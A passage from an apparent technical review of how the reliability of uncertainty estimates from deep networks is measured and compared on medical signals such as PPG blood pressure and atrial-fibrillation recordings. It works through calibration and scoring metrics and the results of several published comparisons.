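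This combination gives up some information. A Gaussian with a mean of 123 and a standard deviation of 11.6 mmHg implies a 7% chance that the pressure exceeds 140. The conformal interval from 102 to 144 shows only that the method can't exclude 140 at the chosen level. A doctor who mainly cares about the 140 mmHg limit could use a one-sided score, which is the true pressure minus the predicted mean, all divided by the standard deviation. If the 90th smallest of the 99 scores were 1.4, the upper bound would be about 139 mmHg, just below the limit. Under exchangeability, bounds computed this way are at or above the true pressure for at least 90% of patients on average.

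## How the reliability of an uncertainty estimate is measured

A sensor in the artery can measure the error in a blood-pressure prediction, but no instrument can measure how uncertain the prediction should have been. Suppose a network predicts 123 mmHg with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and the true pressure is 135 mmHg. The error of 12 mmHg would be unremarkable whether the right standard deviation were 8, 10 or 20 mmHg.

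A good method's stated uncertainty describes the spread of likely errors, not the size of each error. When a stated standard deviation of 10 mmHg is exactly right and the errors are Gaussian, about 8% of the errors are still smaller than 1 mmHg and about 5% are larger than 20 mmHg. If the stated uncertainty always equaled the error, a prediction of 123 mmHg with an uncertainty of 12 mmHg would mean that the true pressure was either 111 or 135 mmHg.

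*A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression* (Schmähling, Martin and Elster, 2021) uses artificial test problems built from known functions, such as sums of four sine waves, with added noise. Because the function is known, researchers can calculate a reference uncertainty with standard statistics and check coverage at a single input. A hospital can't do this, because it can't record the same pulse wave in the same patient again with fresh noise. Scores for real recordings therefore pool many cases and depend on how those cases are grouped.

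### From the whole test set to one patient

Suppose researchers sort the test windows by stated standard deviation and divide them into thirds:

| Windows | Stated standard deviation (mmHg) | Actual root-mean-square error (mmHg) | Gap relative to the stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 8 | 10 | 25% |
| Middle third | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| Highest third | 16 | 14 | 12.5% |
| All windows | 12.1 | 11.8 | 3% |

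The bottom row measures global reliability, which looks excellent. The other rows measure local reliability, which compares windows with similar stated uncertainty. They show that this network is overconfident about the readings a doctor would be most inclined to trust.

The stated uncertainty may be wrong even in the middle third. If half of its windows are clean, with errors of about 7 mmHg, and half are noisy, with errors of about 14 mmHg, the stated 11 mmHg is too high for the clean windows and too low for the noisy ones. Detecting this requires grouping the windows by something other than stated uncertainty, such as signal quality, age or diagnosis. Bench and colleagues call reliability within such groups adaptivity.

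Even a perfectly calibrated network won't get a perfect calibration score when its predictions are grouped by the true diagnosis. Suppose a network gives 100 windows a 70% probability of atrial fibrillation (AF), and 70 of them do show AF, so it is perfectly calibrated. At 70% confidence, it looks underconfident on the 70 windows with AF, where it is always right, and badly overconfident on the other 30, where it is always wrong. Scores by true diagnosis can still show which patients the errors affect. Grouping by what a doctor knows before the diagnosis, such as age or signal quality, avoids this problem.

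The smallest scale is individual reliability, meaning that the uncertainty is right for a particular reading. Bench and colleagues examine it with a two-dimensional histogram of each window's error against its stated uncertainty. They interpret the wide scatter in these plots as a sign of poor individual reliability. The scatter alone is weak evidence, though, because errors vary widely in size even when the stated standard deviations are correct. The plots can show whether the errors spread out as the stated uncertainty grows, and whether some confident predictions were far off.

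### Expected calibration error

The most common score for classification is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the windows into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class. In each bin it compares the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of correct predictions. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of windows in each bin:

ECE = Σ (windows in bin / all windows) × |accuracy − average confidence|

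Suppose 200 of 1,000 windows fall in the 80% to 90% confidence bin, with an average confidence of 84%, and the network classifies 150 of them correctly. Its accuracy in that bin is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.09, and the bin adds 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 to the expected calibration error (ECE). A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for every bin. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The ECE does not distinguish between the two because it ignores the sign of the gap.

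Chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence, the observed accuracy in a bin of ten windows will miss 80% by about 10 percentage points on average. With 1,000 independent windows the average miss is about 1 point, but windows from the same few people are far from independent. Wider bins contain more windows, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within them. For example, among predictions made with 80% confidence, a network could be right for 70% of the windows it calls AF and 90% of those it calls "not AF". If there are equally many of each, the gap in their shared bin is zero.

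Harris and colleagues describe two common alternatives. Adaptive calibration error uses bins with equal numbers of windows, because confidence scores tend to cluster near 100% and would leave the lower equal-width bins almost empty. Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a smooth curve through the data and chooses the amount of smoothing automatically.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins by measuring how much a network's score would improve if its probabilities were corrected as well as possible. Suppose a network outputs 90% for many windows, of which 75% show AF. The average log loss (the cross-entropy described earlier) is 0.655, and replacing 90% with 75% lowers it to 0.562. The difference, 0.092 before rounding, is the calibration error in units of log loss. Earlier work used the same idea but couldn't produce the ordinary calibration gap, here 15 percentage points. *V-ECE*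 produces it by letting the loss depend on the original prediction.

For the ordinary gap, the correction only has to move each prediction in the right direction. If it lowers a prediction of 90%, the program averages the prediction minus the outcome, which is −0.1 for each window with AF and 0.9 for each window without it. If 75% of the windows have AF, the average is 0.15. Predictions that the correction moves in the wrong direction lower the total, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true calibration error, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. On tests built from real classifiers with a known calibration error, the new estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for two classes and the most accurate of five for more classes. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

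### Why calibration alone is not enough

Suppose 380 of 1,000 windows show AF. The earlier program outputs a 38% probability of AF for every window. A network instead assigns a 90% probability of AF to 400 windows, of which 320 show AF, and a 10% probability to the other 600, of which 60 show AF.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% for every window | 0 | 0.236 | 0.664 |
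| Network | 0.04 | 0.122 | 0.413 |

The constant program always assigns 62% confidence to "not AF" and is right 62% of the time, so its ECE is zero even though it can't distinguish one patient from another. The network is far more useful, although it is overconfident when it predicts AF.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of AF and the outcome, which is 1 for AF and 0 otherwise. Like log loss, it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that forecasters get the best expected score under such rules by reporting what they believe. Proper scores also reward predictions that separate AF from non-AF cases, so the network scores better on both measures here.

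The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. If a window without AF gets a 90% probability of AF, its Brier score is 0.81 and its log loss is 2.3. At 99.9%, the Brier score is still below 1, but the log loss is 6.9. A few such windows can dominate the average log loss of a small test set.

Proper scores are also linked to treatment decisions. A clinic might order an ECG whenever the probability of AF exceeds a threshold, and that threshold depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary test. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper score for a yes-or-no outcome adds up the consequences of these decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. Log loss weights a threshold *q* by 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Log loss may therefore be more informative for a clinic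 that wants to act on small probabilities.

### Scores based on entropy

When there are more than two possible diagnoses, confidence (the highest predicted probability) does not show how the remaining probability is divided. A network that assigns 50% to atrial fibrillation and 50% to atrial flutter has the same confidence as one that assigns 50% to atrial fibrillation and divides the rest among three other rhythms. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account, and dividing it by its maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 for any number of classes.

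The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) sorts windows into bins by this entropy and compares each bin's average entropy with its error rate. For two classes, Bench and colleagues halve the entropy, so that a coin flip, with an entropy of 1, matches an error rate of 0.5. But between certainty and a coin flip, half the entropy differs from the error rate even when the network's confidence matches its accuracy. A network that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an error rate of 0.10, but half its entropy is 0.23.

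*Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (Thompson and Desai, 2026) proposes the variation calibration error (VCE), which compares two entropies in each bin. The first is computed from the average predicted probabilities, with each prediction's probabilities sorted from highest to lowest before averaging. The second is computed from how often the true class was the network's first choice, second choice and so on. If confidence replaces entropy, the formula becomes the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE).

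The contribution of a single bin of AF predictions shows how the three scores differ:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE gap | UCE gap | VCE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 97% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 |

UCE penalises the calibrated network and gives the overconfident one a nearly perfect score, which is why it ranks methods so differently from the other scores. In Bench and colleagues' AF comparison, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of every network they applied it to but more than doubled the UCE. The earlier dropout experiments also measured UCE, as the gap between the error rate and half the entropy, so the growth of that gap with the dropout rate may largely reflect this flaw.

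Thompson and Desai tested ECE, VCE and UCE on simulated predictions that were calibrated by design. They drew random class probabilities and then drew each "true" class from those probabilities, for 3 and 10 classes and up to ten million cases. ECE and VCE fell towards zero as the number of cases grew, while UCE levelled off well above it. They have not yet proved this in general, but it suggests that UCE is a poor test of calibration, because calibrated predictions should score close to zero.

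VCE also has a flaw. With two classes, it cannot distinguish 20% accuracy from 80% because both have the same entropy, as the last row of the table shows. Accuracy that low is rare over a whole test set, but it can easily occur when researchers score only the windows that truly show AF. Researchers should therefore report VCE alongside a score that depends on which answer was right.

### Scores for blood pressure

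The basic score for intervals is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. Bench and colleagues divide coverage by its target, so a value of 0.95 for 68% intervals means they contained about 65% of the true pressures. The coverage calibration error is the sum of the squared differences between coverage and its target at many target levels. Coverage counts a miss of 1 mmHg the same as a miss of 60 mmHg, which makes it robust to outliers but hides how serious the misses are.

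The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) compares the stated standard deviation with the actual error. It groups the windows by stated uncertainty into bins of equal size, and averages the relative gap between stated and actual error across the bins. In the table of thirds above, the gaps are 25%, 0% and 12.5%, so the ENCE is 0.125. The ENCE can reveal problems that a global average can miss, but it is sensitive to outliers. If 100 windows have a root-mean-square error of 10 mmHg, changing one error to 100 mmHg raises the root-mean-square error to about 14 mmHg. Harris and colleagues point out that the ENCE of a well-calibrated method grows with the square root of the number of bins. Going from 15 to 60 bins would roughly double it, so ENCE values are comparable only if the binning is the same.

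If a model predicted the overall distribution of blood pressures for every patient, such as a Gaussian with a mean of 115 mmHg and a standard deviation of 19 mmHg, it would have correct coverage at every level and an expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) near zero, but its predictions would not distinguish one patient from another. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore also judge forecasts by their sharpness, which is how concentrated the predicted distributions are.

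The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines both aims in one number. Let *F*(*x*) be the stated probability that the pressure is at most *x*. A perfect prediction would jump from 0 to 1 at the true pressure *y*, and the CRPS adds up the squared distance from that step:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

CRPS is in mmHg, and lower is better. For a method that returns a single number, it equals the absolute error. The earlier ensemble predicted 123 mmHg with a standard deviation of 11.6. If the true pressure is 130, the CRPS is 4.3; at 160, it is 30.5, about seven times as high. The error term in the Gaussian likelihood loss would be 28 times as high, so CRPS is less sensitive to a few large errors. For a calibrated Gaussian, the average CRPS is about 0.56 times the standard deviation. The program that outputs the same distribution for everyone would score 10.7, and a calibrated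 network with a standard deviation of 11.6 would score 6.5.

The Winkler score serves a similar purpose for methods that return only intervals. It is the width of the interval plus, if the true value lies outside, 2/α times the distance from that value to the nearest endpoint. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 40. An interval from 100 to 140 mmHg scores 40 if it contains the true pressure. If the true pressure is 150, the score is 40 + 40 × 10 = 440.

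With a multiplier of 40, the best interval leaves 2.5% of true pressures above it and 2.5% below. Raising the upper end by 1 mmHg adds 1 to the score of every window and subtracts 40 from the score of each window whose true pressure is still above the interval. This lowers the total score as long as more than one window in 40, or 2.5%, has a true pressure above the upper end. The same applies to the lower end. According to *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020), the score goes back to Winkler in 1972 and penalises misses above and below equally. A doctor who worries more about missing high pressure than low pressure may want a different scoring rule.

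The Winkler score also doesn't depend on exchangeability, and *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends proper scores like it when that assumption fails. But conformal methods can return infinite intervals when they have too few calibration cases, which would make the average score infinite. That paper scores only the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately.

### When shorter intervals are worse

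Papers on conformal prediction usually report coverage and average interval width, and treat the method with shorter intervals at the same coverage as the better one. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can come out ahead on this comparison by giving some patients useless intervals. In its example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor gives every patient the interval from 0 to 4 years, which has 60% coverage. A second doctor gives a random three-quarters of patients the interval from 0 to 5 years and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. The second doctor's coverage is also 60% (0.75 × 80%), and the average width is 3.75 years instead of 4. But a quarter of the second doctor's patients get a worthless answer, and the same patient could get a different answer by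 asking again.

Any conformal method can return an empty or single-point interval for a small random share of cases and slightly wider intervals for the others, which sometimes reduces the average width without reducing coverage. When Min and colleagues did this on artificial data with a 90% coverage target, the average width fell from 22.9 to 22.6 and coverage stayed at about 90%. The noise in these data had two separate peaks, so raising the coverage of the remaining intervals required little extra width. With Gaussian errors, the same change increases the average width. For errors with a standard deviation of 11.6 mmHg, an ordinary 90% interval is the prediction ± 19 mmHg. If 5% of patients received a single point, the others would need ± 22.5 mmHg to maintain 90% coverage overall, and the average would be about ± 21 mmHg.

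Researchers can accidentally produce an effect similar to giving patients empty intervals at random. Many conformal methods scale their intervals with a second network, whose outputs vary between training runs. If a researcher trains it several times and reports the run with the shortest intervals, those intervals may be short only by luck. Checking coverage within patient groups wouldn't necessarily reveal randomly assigned empty intervals, because they are spread across all groups. Min and colleagues therefore propose also reporting interval stability, which measures how much the interval for the same input varies between runs.

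A proper score, such as the Winkler score, would also penalize Bob. At 60% coverage, this score is the interval's width plus five times the distance by which the interval misses the outcome, so lower is better. For a patient who recovers after three years, Alice's interval scores 4 and Bob's "immediately" scores 15. Interval stability is still useful, because the Winkler score measures the average quality of the intervals and doesn't show whether a patient would get the same interval twice.

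### Comparing methods with different outputs

An ensemble can return a Gaussian, quantile regression returns a few quantiles, and conformal prediction returns an interval. A Gaussian is easy to convert to an interval, which is enough to check coverage. ENCE and CRPS need more information than a single interval provides, and converting an interval to a Gaussian requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

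Bench and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each interval, with its mean at the midpoint and its standard deviation set by the width. Suppose a quantile network returns a 68% interval from 108 to 122 mmHg and a 95% interval from 100 to 140. The narrow interval gives a Gaussian with a mean of 115 and a standard deviation of 7, and the wide one gives a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of about 10. The same output for the same patient therefore produces two different predictions. The chance of a pressure above 140 is about 2% in the network's output, but 0.02% under the Gaussian from the narrow interval.

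The conversion discarded the skew, which indicated that the pressure might be much higher than expected. It also moved the central prediction, because Bench and colleagues calculated the average error from the midpoint instead of the predicted median. A poor ENCE or CRPS may therefore reflect the conversion more than the method. Bench and colleagues also mention drawing random values between the two ends and smoothing them into a distribution, but this too assumes a shape that the method does not specify.

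To calculate ECE or log loss from the Venn–ABERS range for the probability of AF, Bench and colleagues converted the range from *p*₀ to *p*₁ into the single probability *p*₁/(1 − *p*₀ + *p*₁). The earlier range from 33% to 100% becomes 60%, and so does a range from 59% to 61%. The conversion discards the width of the range, so reporting it cannot improve any of a method's scores.

For blood pressure, the Winkler score would avoid much of this problem. Every method can produce a 95% interval without extra assumptions, and the score penalizes both wide intervals and values that fall outside them. It tests one coverage level at a time, so a fair comparison would repeat it at several levels and use CRPS only for methods that predict a full distribution.

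## Which methods are most reliable on data like the training data

In the broadest comparison on medical time series, Bench and colleagues tested eight techniques on PPG signals and found that none was the most reliable throughout. Dropout and ensembles performed about equally well. Corrections using held-out data usually helped, but they reduced coverage when the networks estimated the blood pressure of new patients.

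### How the comparison worked

Four of the techniques produce uncertainty estimates directly: a single network with fixed weights (the MAP baseline), Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, and, for blood pressure only, quantile regression. The other four use a calibration set to correct existing estimates: temperature scaling (variance scaling for blood pressure), isotonic regression, conformal prediction for blood-pressure intervals, and Venn–ABERS for AF.

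For AF, Bench and colleagues used the DeepBeat wrist recordings and kept each person's windows in a single set, with 34 people in the calibration set and 24 in the test set. For blood pressure, they split VitalDB in two ways. In the shared-patient split, 1,293 patients supplied windows to every set. In the separate-patient split, 1,158 patients supplied windows for training, 90 for validation, 45 for calibration and 144 for testing. They did not deliberately change the device, the hospital or the noise level in any of these tests.

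They trained every method on two convolutional networks, a one-dimensional version of AlexNet and a larger residual network, whose shortcuts carry signals past some layers. Each ensemble had five members, and for dropout they ran 50 passes per window. The main text gives a dropout rate of 5% for blood pressure, but the appendix lists 20% for the smaller network. For AF, they kept the version of each network that ranked the validation windows best, regardless of calibration.

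### Atrial fibrillation

Each cell below gives the smaller network's result first. The last column is the share of AF windows that the network gave more than a 50% probability of AF.

| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | Log loss | AF windows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.122 / 0.098 | 1.153 / 1.169 | 67% / 64% |
| Dropout | 0.071 / 0.087 | 0.880 / 1.053 | 54% / 69% |
| Ensemble | 0.076 / 0.074 | 0.927 / 0.973 | 54% / 61% |
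| Dropout + temperature scaling | 0.068 / 0.078 | 0.749 / 0.691 | 54% / 69% |
| Ensemble + temperature scaling | 0.081 / 0.075 | 0.734 / 0.692 | 54% / 61% |
| Dropout + isotonic regression | 0.048 / 0.055 | 0.734 / 0.712 | 36% / 48% |
| Ensemble + isotonic regression | 0.062 / 0.050 | 0.705 / 0.682 | 37% / 46% |
| Venn–ABERS | 0.055 / 0.055 | 0.739 / 0.691 | 45% / 52% |

The single networks ranked the windows fairly well, but their probabilities were poor because they were far too confident. The earlier program that output 38% for every window has a log loss of about 0.66 with natural logarithms, or 0.96 with base-2 logarithms. Bench and colleagues don't specify the base, but the single networks did worse than this program either way. A random AF window still scored higher than a random window without AF 81% of the time on the smaller network and 84% on the larger one.

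Dropout and ensembles both reduced this overconfidence, and neither was clearly better. Dropout had the lower calibration error on the smaller network, while the ensemble had the lower error on the larger one. Bench and colleagues found no evidence that ensembles benefit from covering more of the plausible weight settings.

Temperature scaling shows why one score is not enough. It slightly raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of both ensembles but cut their log loss by more than a fifth. The ensembles were overconfident before the correction and underconfident after it. ECE does not distinguish between the two, whereas log loss fell because the confident mistakes became less confident. The overcorrection also suggests that the networks made mistakes more often on the 34 people in the calibration set than on the 24 in the test set.

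Isotonic regression gave the lowest calibration error on both networks, but it also lowered the share of AF windows found. In the calibration set, fewer than half of the windows that the networks scored slightly above 50% showed AF, so the correction moved their probabilities below 50%. A clinic could lower its cut-off to recover the missed AF windows, but isotonic regression gives whole groups of windows the same probability, and a cut-off must include or exclude each group as a whole. If the clinic wants to clear more than 80% of the windows without AF, the smaller network with dropout can find 64% of the AF windows before the correction but only 43% after it. The smaller network's ensemble finds 69% in both cases, so the loss depends on where the boundaries between groups fall.

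### Is it fair to group windows by the true diagnosis?

Bench and colleagues also calculated the calibration error separately for windows with and without AF. For dropout on the smaller network, the results were as follows:

| | Error on non-AF windows | Error on AF windows | Non-AF windows cleared | AF windows found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before isotonic regression | 0.023 | 0.222 | 86% | 54% |
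| After isotonic regression | 0.229 | 0.338 | 95% | 36% |

The overall error fell from 0.071 to 0.048, but the error within each diagnosis rose. Bench and colleagues conclude that the methods favour overall reliability, with a bias towards the more common class. QUMPHY, the European project behind the experiments, later explained in its *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) that there are more windows without AF, so they have more influence on both the training loss and the fit of the correction.

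The rise in these errors is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because even perfect probabilities fail this test, as an earlier section explained. After the correction, the network correctly classified about 95% of the windows without AF and 36% of those with it, or 73% overall. A calibrated network with that accuracy would have an average confidence of 73%. If its average confidence were the same in both groups, it would look underconfident by 22 points on windows without AF and overconfident by 37 points on windows with it. The reported errors are 23 and 34 points, so the difference in accuracy is enough to explain nearly all of them.

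The low error of 0.023 before the correction is also misleading. Before the correction, the network was right on about 74% of all windows, but its confidence was about 7 points higher. On windows without AF, it was right 86% of the time, so its excessive confidence happened to be close to its accuracy.

A fairer test would group windows by the network's answer, because a doctor can see that answer. Bench and colleagues don't report calibration this way, but the table shows how often each answer was right. The correction raised the share of "AF" answers that were correct from 70% to 81%, but lowered the share for "not AF" answers from 76% to 71%. It may therefore be a bad choice for a screening programme meant to miss as few cases as possible, even though overall calibration improved.

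The choice of test also affects the choice of method. Bench and colleagues selected AF methods by the average of the errors on AF and non-AF windows, and named the larger network's ensemble the best, both with and without temperature scaling. In their table, dropout on the same network has the same average as the ensemble without temperature scaling, 0.0995. More importantly, a calibrated network can score well on this criterion only if it rarely makes mistakes, so the criterion can favor a network whose overconfidence happens to suit one of the two groups.

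### Blood pressure in familiar and new patients

The blood pressure scores can be compared without this problem. The table shows the larger network's systolic results. Coverage is the share of true pressures inside intervals meant to contain 68% of them. Lower values are better for both ENCE, which measures local calibration, and CRPS, which is in mmHg.

| Method | Coverage, shared patients | ENCE, shared | CRPS, shared | Coverage, separate patients | ENCE, separate | CRPS, separate |
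|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 66% | 0.133 | 6.63 | 65% | 0.109 | 8.81 |
| Dropout | 74% | 0.062 | 5.99 | 67% | 0.058 | 8.85 |
| Ensemble | 76% | 0.103 | 6.18 | 68% | 0.041 | 8.71 |
| Quantile regression | 65% | 0.139 | 6.73 | 65% | 0.099 | 8.91 |
| Ensemble + variance scaling | 70% | 0.082 | 6.16 | 63% | 0.107 | 8.72 |
| Quantile regression + variance scaling | 71% | 0.027 | 6.71 | 64% | 0.112 | 8.92 |
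| Single network + conformal | 68% | 0.073 | 6.62 | 59% | 0.231 | 8.88 |
| Quantile regression + conformal | 67% | 0.093 | 6.72 | 61% | 0.173 | 8.95 |

With shared patients, the conformal prediction correction moved the coverage of the single network and quantile regression close to the target, and the variance scaling correction brought the stated errors of quantile regression much closer to the actual ones. Conformal prediction was best on coverage, corrected quantile regression on ENCE, and dropout on CRPS, so the best method depends on the score.

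A lower ENCE did not always mean a more useful prediction. Quantile regression with isotonic regression on the smaller network had the lowest systolic ENCE in the shared-patient test, 0.016, but its predictions were off by 10.5 mmHg on average, compared with 8.4 mmHg for dropout on the larger network. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. All the methods on the smaller network had a systolic CRPS between 7.27 and 7.53, worse than any result on the larger network.

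The ensemble's intervals were too wide, even though each of its members was slightly overconfident, because averaging reduces the error while disagreement between the networks adds to the predicted variance. Suppose five networks each predict a variance of 121, which matches their own average squared error, and the variance between their predictions is 14. Averaging the predictions lowers the squared error to 121 − 14 = 107, but the law of total variance raises the predicted variance to 121 + 14 = 135. The ensemble's predicted standard deviation is then 11.6 mmHg, while that of its errors is 10.3 mmHg, so its 68% intervals contain about 74% of the true pressures. Dropout tends to have the same effect. Averaging therefore corrects overconfidence but can make an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident.

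When the test patients were not in the training data, a single network was somewhat overconfident. The extra width of the ensemble's intervals was about right for these patients, and the intervals contained 68% of their systolic pressures. QUMPHY lists the ensembles of both networks and dropout on the larger network as the three most reliable methods in this test, judged by the average ENCE for systolic and diastolic pressure. The differences between the three were not statistically significant.

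By contrast, every correction that Bench and colleagues applied to the 68% intervals made them worse for new patients, lowering coverage on both networks and for both pressures. The drop was largest for the single larger network, where conformal prediction took systolic coverage from 65% to 59%. Conformal prediction sets the interval width to reach 68% coverage on the calibration set. Since coverage fell, it must have narrowed the intervals, so the original ones must have covered more than 68% of the pressures in that set. The 45 calibration patients were evidently easier to predict than the 144 test patients.

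Bench and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test patients may have been too different for the method's assumptions to hold, or that the implementation was faulty. They don't draw firm conclusions about the methods from this split. The small calibration set could also explain much of the shortfall. In the extreme case described earlier, where the 45 people supply only 45 separate scores, the coverage of a 68% interval has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a shortfall of 9 points would be unremarkable. The small set could also explain why all the corrections failed in the same direction, since they all relied on the same 45 people.

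The wider 95% intervals degraded less. For the single larger network, conformal prediction changed systolic coverage from 94% to 95% and diastolic coverage from 94% to 92%. A hospital that uses only 95% intervals might therefore not notice that the narrower ones had become unreliable.

The methods differ little in CRPS relative to the difficulty of the task. Predicting the same Gaussian for every patient would score 10.7 mmHg, according to the estimate in an earlier section. On separate patients, the methods in the table scored about 2 mmHg better than that, and the best and worst differed by only 0.24 mmHg. Someone choosing a method for new patients would probably gain more from better training data than from a better uncertainty technique.

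### Few people and one setting per method

The AF rankings are based on very few people. If the five people without AF in the test set supplied equal numbers of windows, each accounts for about 12% of the test set. If the network had been 20 points less accurate on one of them, overall accuracy would have been 2.5 points lower, slightly more than the 2.3 points by which isotonic regression improved the calibration of dropout on the smaller network. The comparison therefore can't rank methods whose errors differ by one or two points. The drop in log loss after correction is more convincing because it was large and occurred on both networks.

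Recording conditions may also matter. DeepBeat combines data from people awaiting cardioversion (a procedure that restores a normal heart rhythm), taking exercise stress tests and going about their daily lives. If most AF windows come from patients resting before the procedure and most other windows come from people who were moving, a network could partly rely on movement to tell them apart. Its probabilities could then be well calibrated on DeepBeat but wrong for a resting person without AF.

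Bench and colleagues tested each method with one setting per network, and they note that a larger dropout rate could have made the difference between dropout and ensembles clearer. In their 2025 experiments on AF, changing the dropout rate affected calibration more than most changes of method did in this study. Using an ensemble with more members, or stopping a single network's training when its log loss was lowest, might also have changed the ranking of the methods.

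### Holter recordings

Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues compared 11 methods on Holter ECGs in *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection* (2026). They trained an 18-layer residual network on 10-second, two-lead windows from two collections, LTAF (84 patients) and IRIDIA-AF (152 patients), and tested it on other patients from the same collection. The test sets held about a tenth of each collection, or roughly eight and fifteen patients. The ensembles had four members.

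Two of their methods make ensembles cheaper. In a batch ensemble, all members share one large matrix of weights in each layer, and each member rescales its rows and columns with its own small set of multipliers. A packed ensemble divides one network into several smaller ones that run side by side. The table gives the calibration error for eight of the twelve networks they tested, including the single-network baseline:

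| Method | LTAF | IRIDIA-AF |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.230 | 0.091 |
| Dropout | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| Ensemble | 0.092 | 0.054 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| SWAG | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.089 | 0.069 |

The packed ensemble did best on both collections, with 0.07 million weights against 1 million for the ordinary ensemble. This is surprising because members that share weights or are much smaller might be expected to do worse. Small networks may have been less prone to memorising the training patients. Rahman and colleagues did not test a network of that size on its own, so the benefit of being small can't be separated from the benefit of averaging. The packed ensemble's lead was 0.085 on LTAF but only 0.008 on IRIDIA-AF, the larger collection.

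Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. Rahman and colleagues call the single network overconfident on LTAF, but it classified 93% of the windows correctly, so overconfidence can explain at most 7 points of the 23-point calibration error. The rest must come from underconfidence or an unusual definition of confidence. Underconfidence is plausible because they trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to windows the network already classifies well and so does less to increase its confidence. The packed ensemble's log loss on LTAF is 0.438, but a network with 99.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.007 should score a few hundredths. The log losses therefore don't help rank the methods, and the order of the calibration errors needs confirmation on more patients.

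### Signals from a forearm muscle

Aydoğan and Cantürk's hand-position experiment seems to contradict the AF results. It used an ensemble of three small networks and 30 dropout passes at a 30% dropout rate. The reported calibration error was 0.024 for plain softmax, 0.133 for the ensemble and 0.163 for dropout. The confidence values from the two averaging methods appeared much too low.

The proper scores show no such difference. The log loss was 1.053 for softmax, 1.051 for the ensemble and 1.046 for dropout, and all three had a Brier score of 0.112. If dropout had lowered confidence to 16 points below accuracy, both scores should have been noticeably worse.

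The likely explanation is that Aydoğan and Cantürk used "confidence" in two senses. They measured the uncertainty of dropout and the ensemble by entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. In a calibrated network, the average entropy equals the expected log loss, and the log loss of 1.046 is 65% of the maximum entropy for five classes. If confidence means one minus that share, it averages 35%. Accuracy was 51%, so even a calibrated network would show a gap of 16 points, which is the error they reported for dropout. On this reading, dropout was about as well calibrated as plain softmax, and the three methods tied.

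### Where the rankings agree

Dropout and ensembles performed similarly on wrist PPG, Holter ECG and forearm muscle data. In the AF comparisons, their calibration errors differed by at most 0.013 (Bench and colleagues) and by 0.003 (Rahman and colleagues). In the muscle experiment, their log losses differed by 0.005. Because the datasets, networks and dropout rates were quite different, this agreement is stronger evidence than any single study's ranking of the two methods.

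In the 2025 experiments by Bench and colleagues, dropout ranked AF windows better than the variational method IVON at every setting. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that a closely related method, iVOGN, ranked windows worse than dropout on both collections and had twice dropout's calibration error on IRIDIA-AF.

Averaging clearly improved on a single network in both AF studies but gave no meaningful gain in the muscle experiment. This may be because the single AF networks were badly calibrated, while the muscle network had little miscalibration to correct. It would therefore make sense to check a single network's calibration on people outside the training set before trying anything more elaborate.

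If averaging does help, computing and storage needs are a reasonable basis for choosing between dropout and an ensemble. QUMPHY timed blood-pressure predictions on one core of a laptop processor. A single pass took 0.05 seconds on the larger network and 0.16 seconds on the smaller one, which was slower despite its lower capacity. Fifty dropout passes took 2.7 and 9.4 seconds respectively, so the smaller network took almost as long to process a 10-second window as the window itself lasts. Five ensemble members would take about 0.25 and 0.8 seconds. Variance scaling and isotonic regression added less than a millionth of a second. Dropout takes less computation to train and less space to store, but a device that makes predictions all day could run a five-network ensemble with about a tenth of the computation needed for fifty dropout passes.

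## Whether the stated doubt rises when patients, devices or noise change

Most of the results so far come from test patients in the same collection of recordings as the training patients. A hospital that adopts a network will use it on other people and with other sensors, where its errors will usually be larger. The uncertainty from ensembles and Bayesian methods is supposed to rise in these cases, because the networks' predictions should differ more on unfamiliar signals. But this rise is only useful if it roughly matches the rise in error. If the stated standard deviation goes from 11 to 12 mmHg while the errors double, the intervals become more misleading even though they are wider.

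### Damaging the signal on purpose

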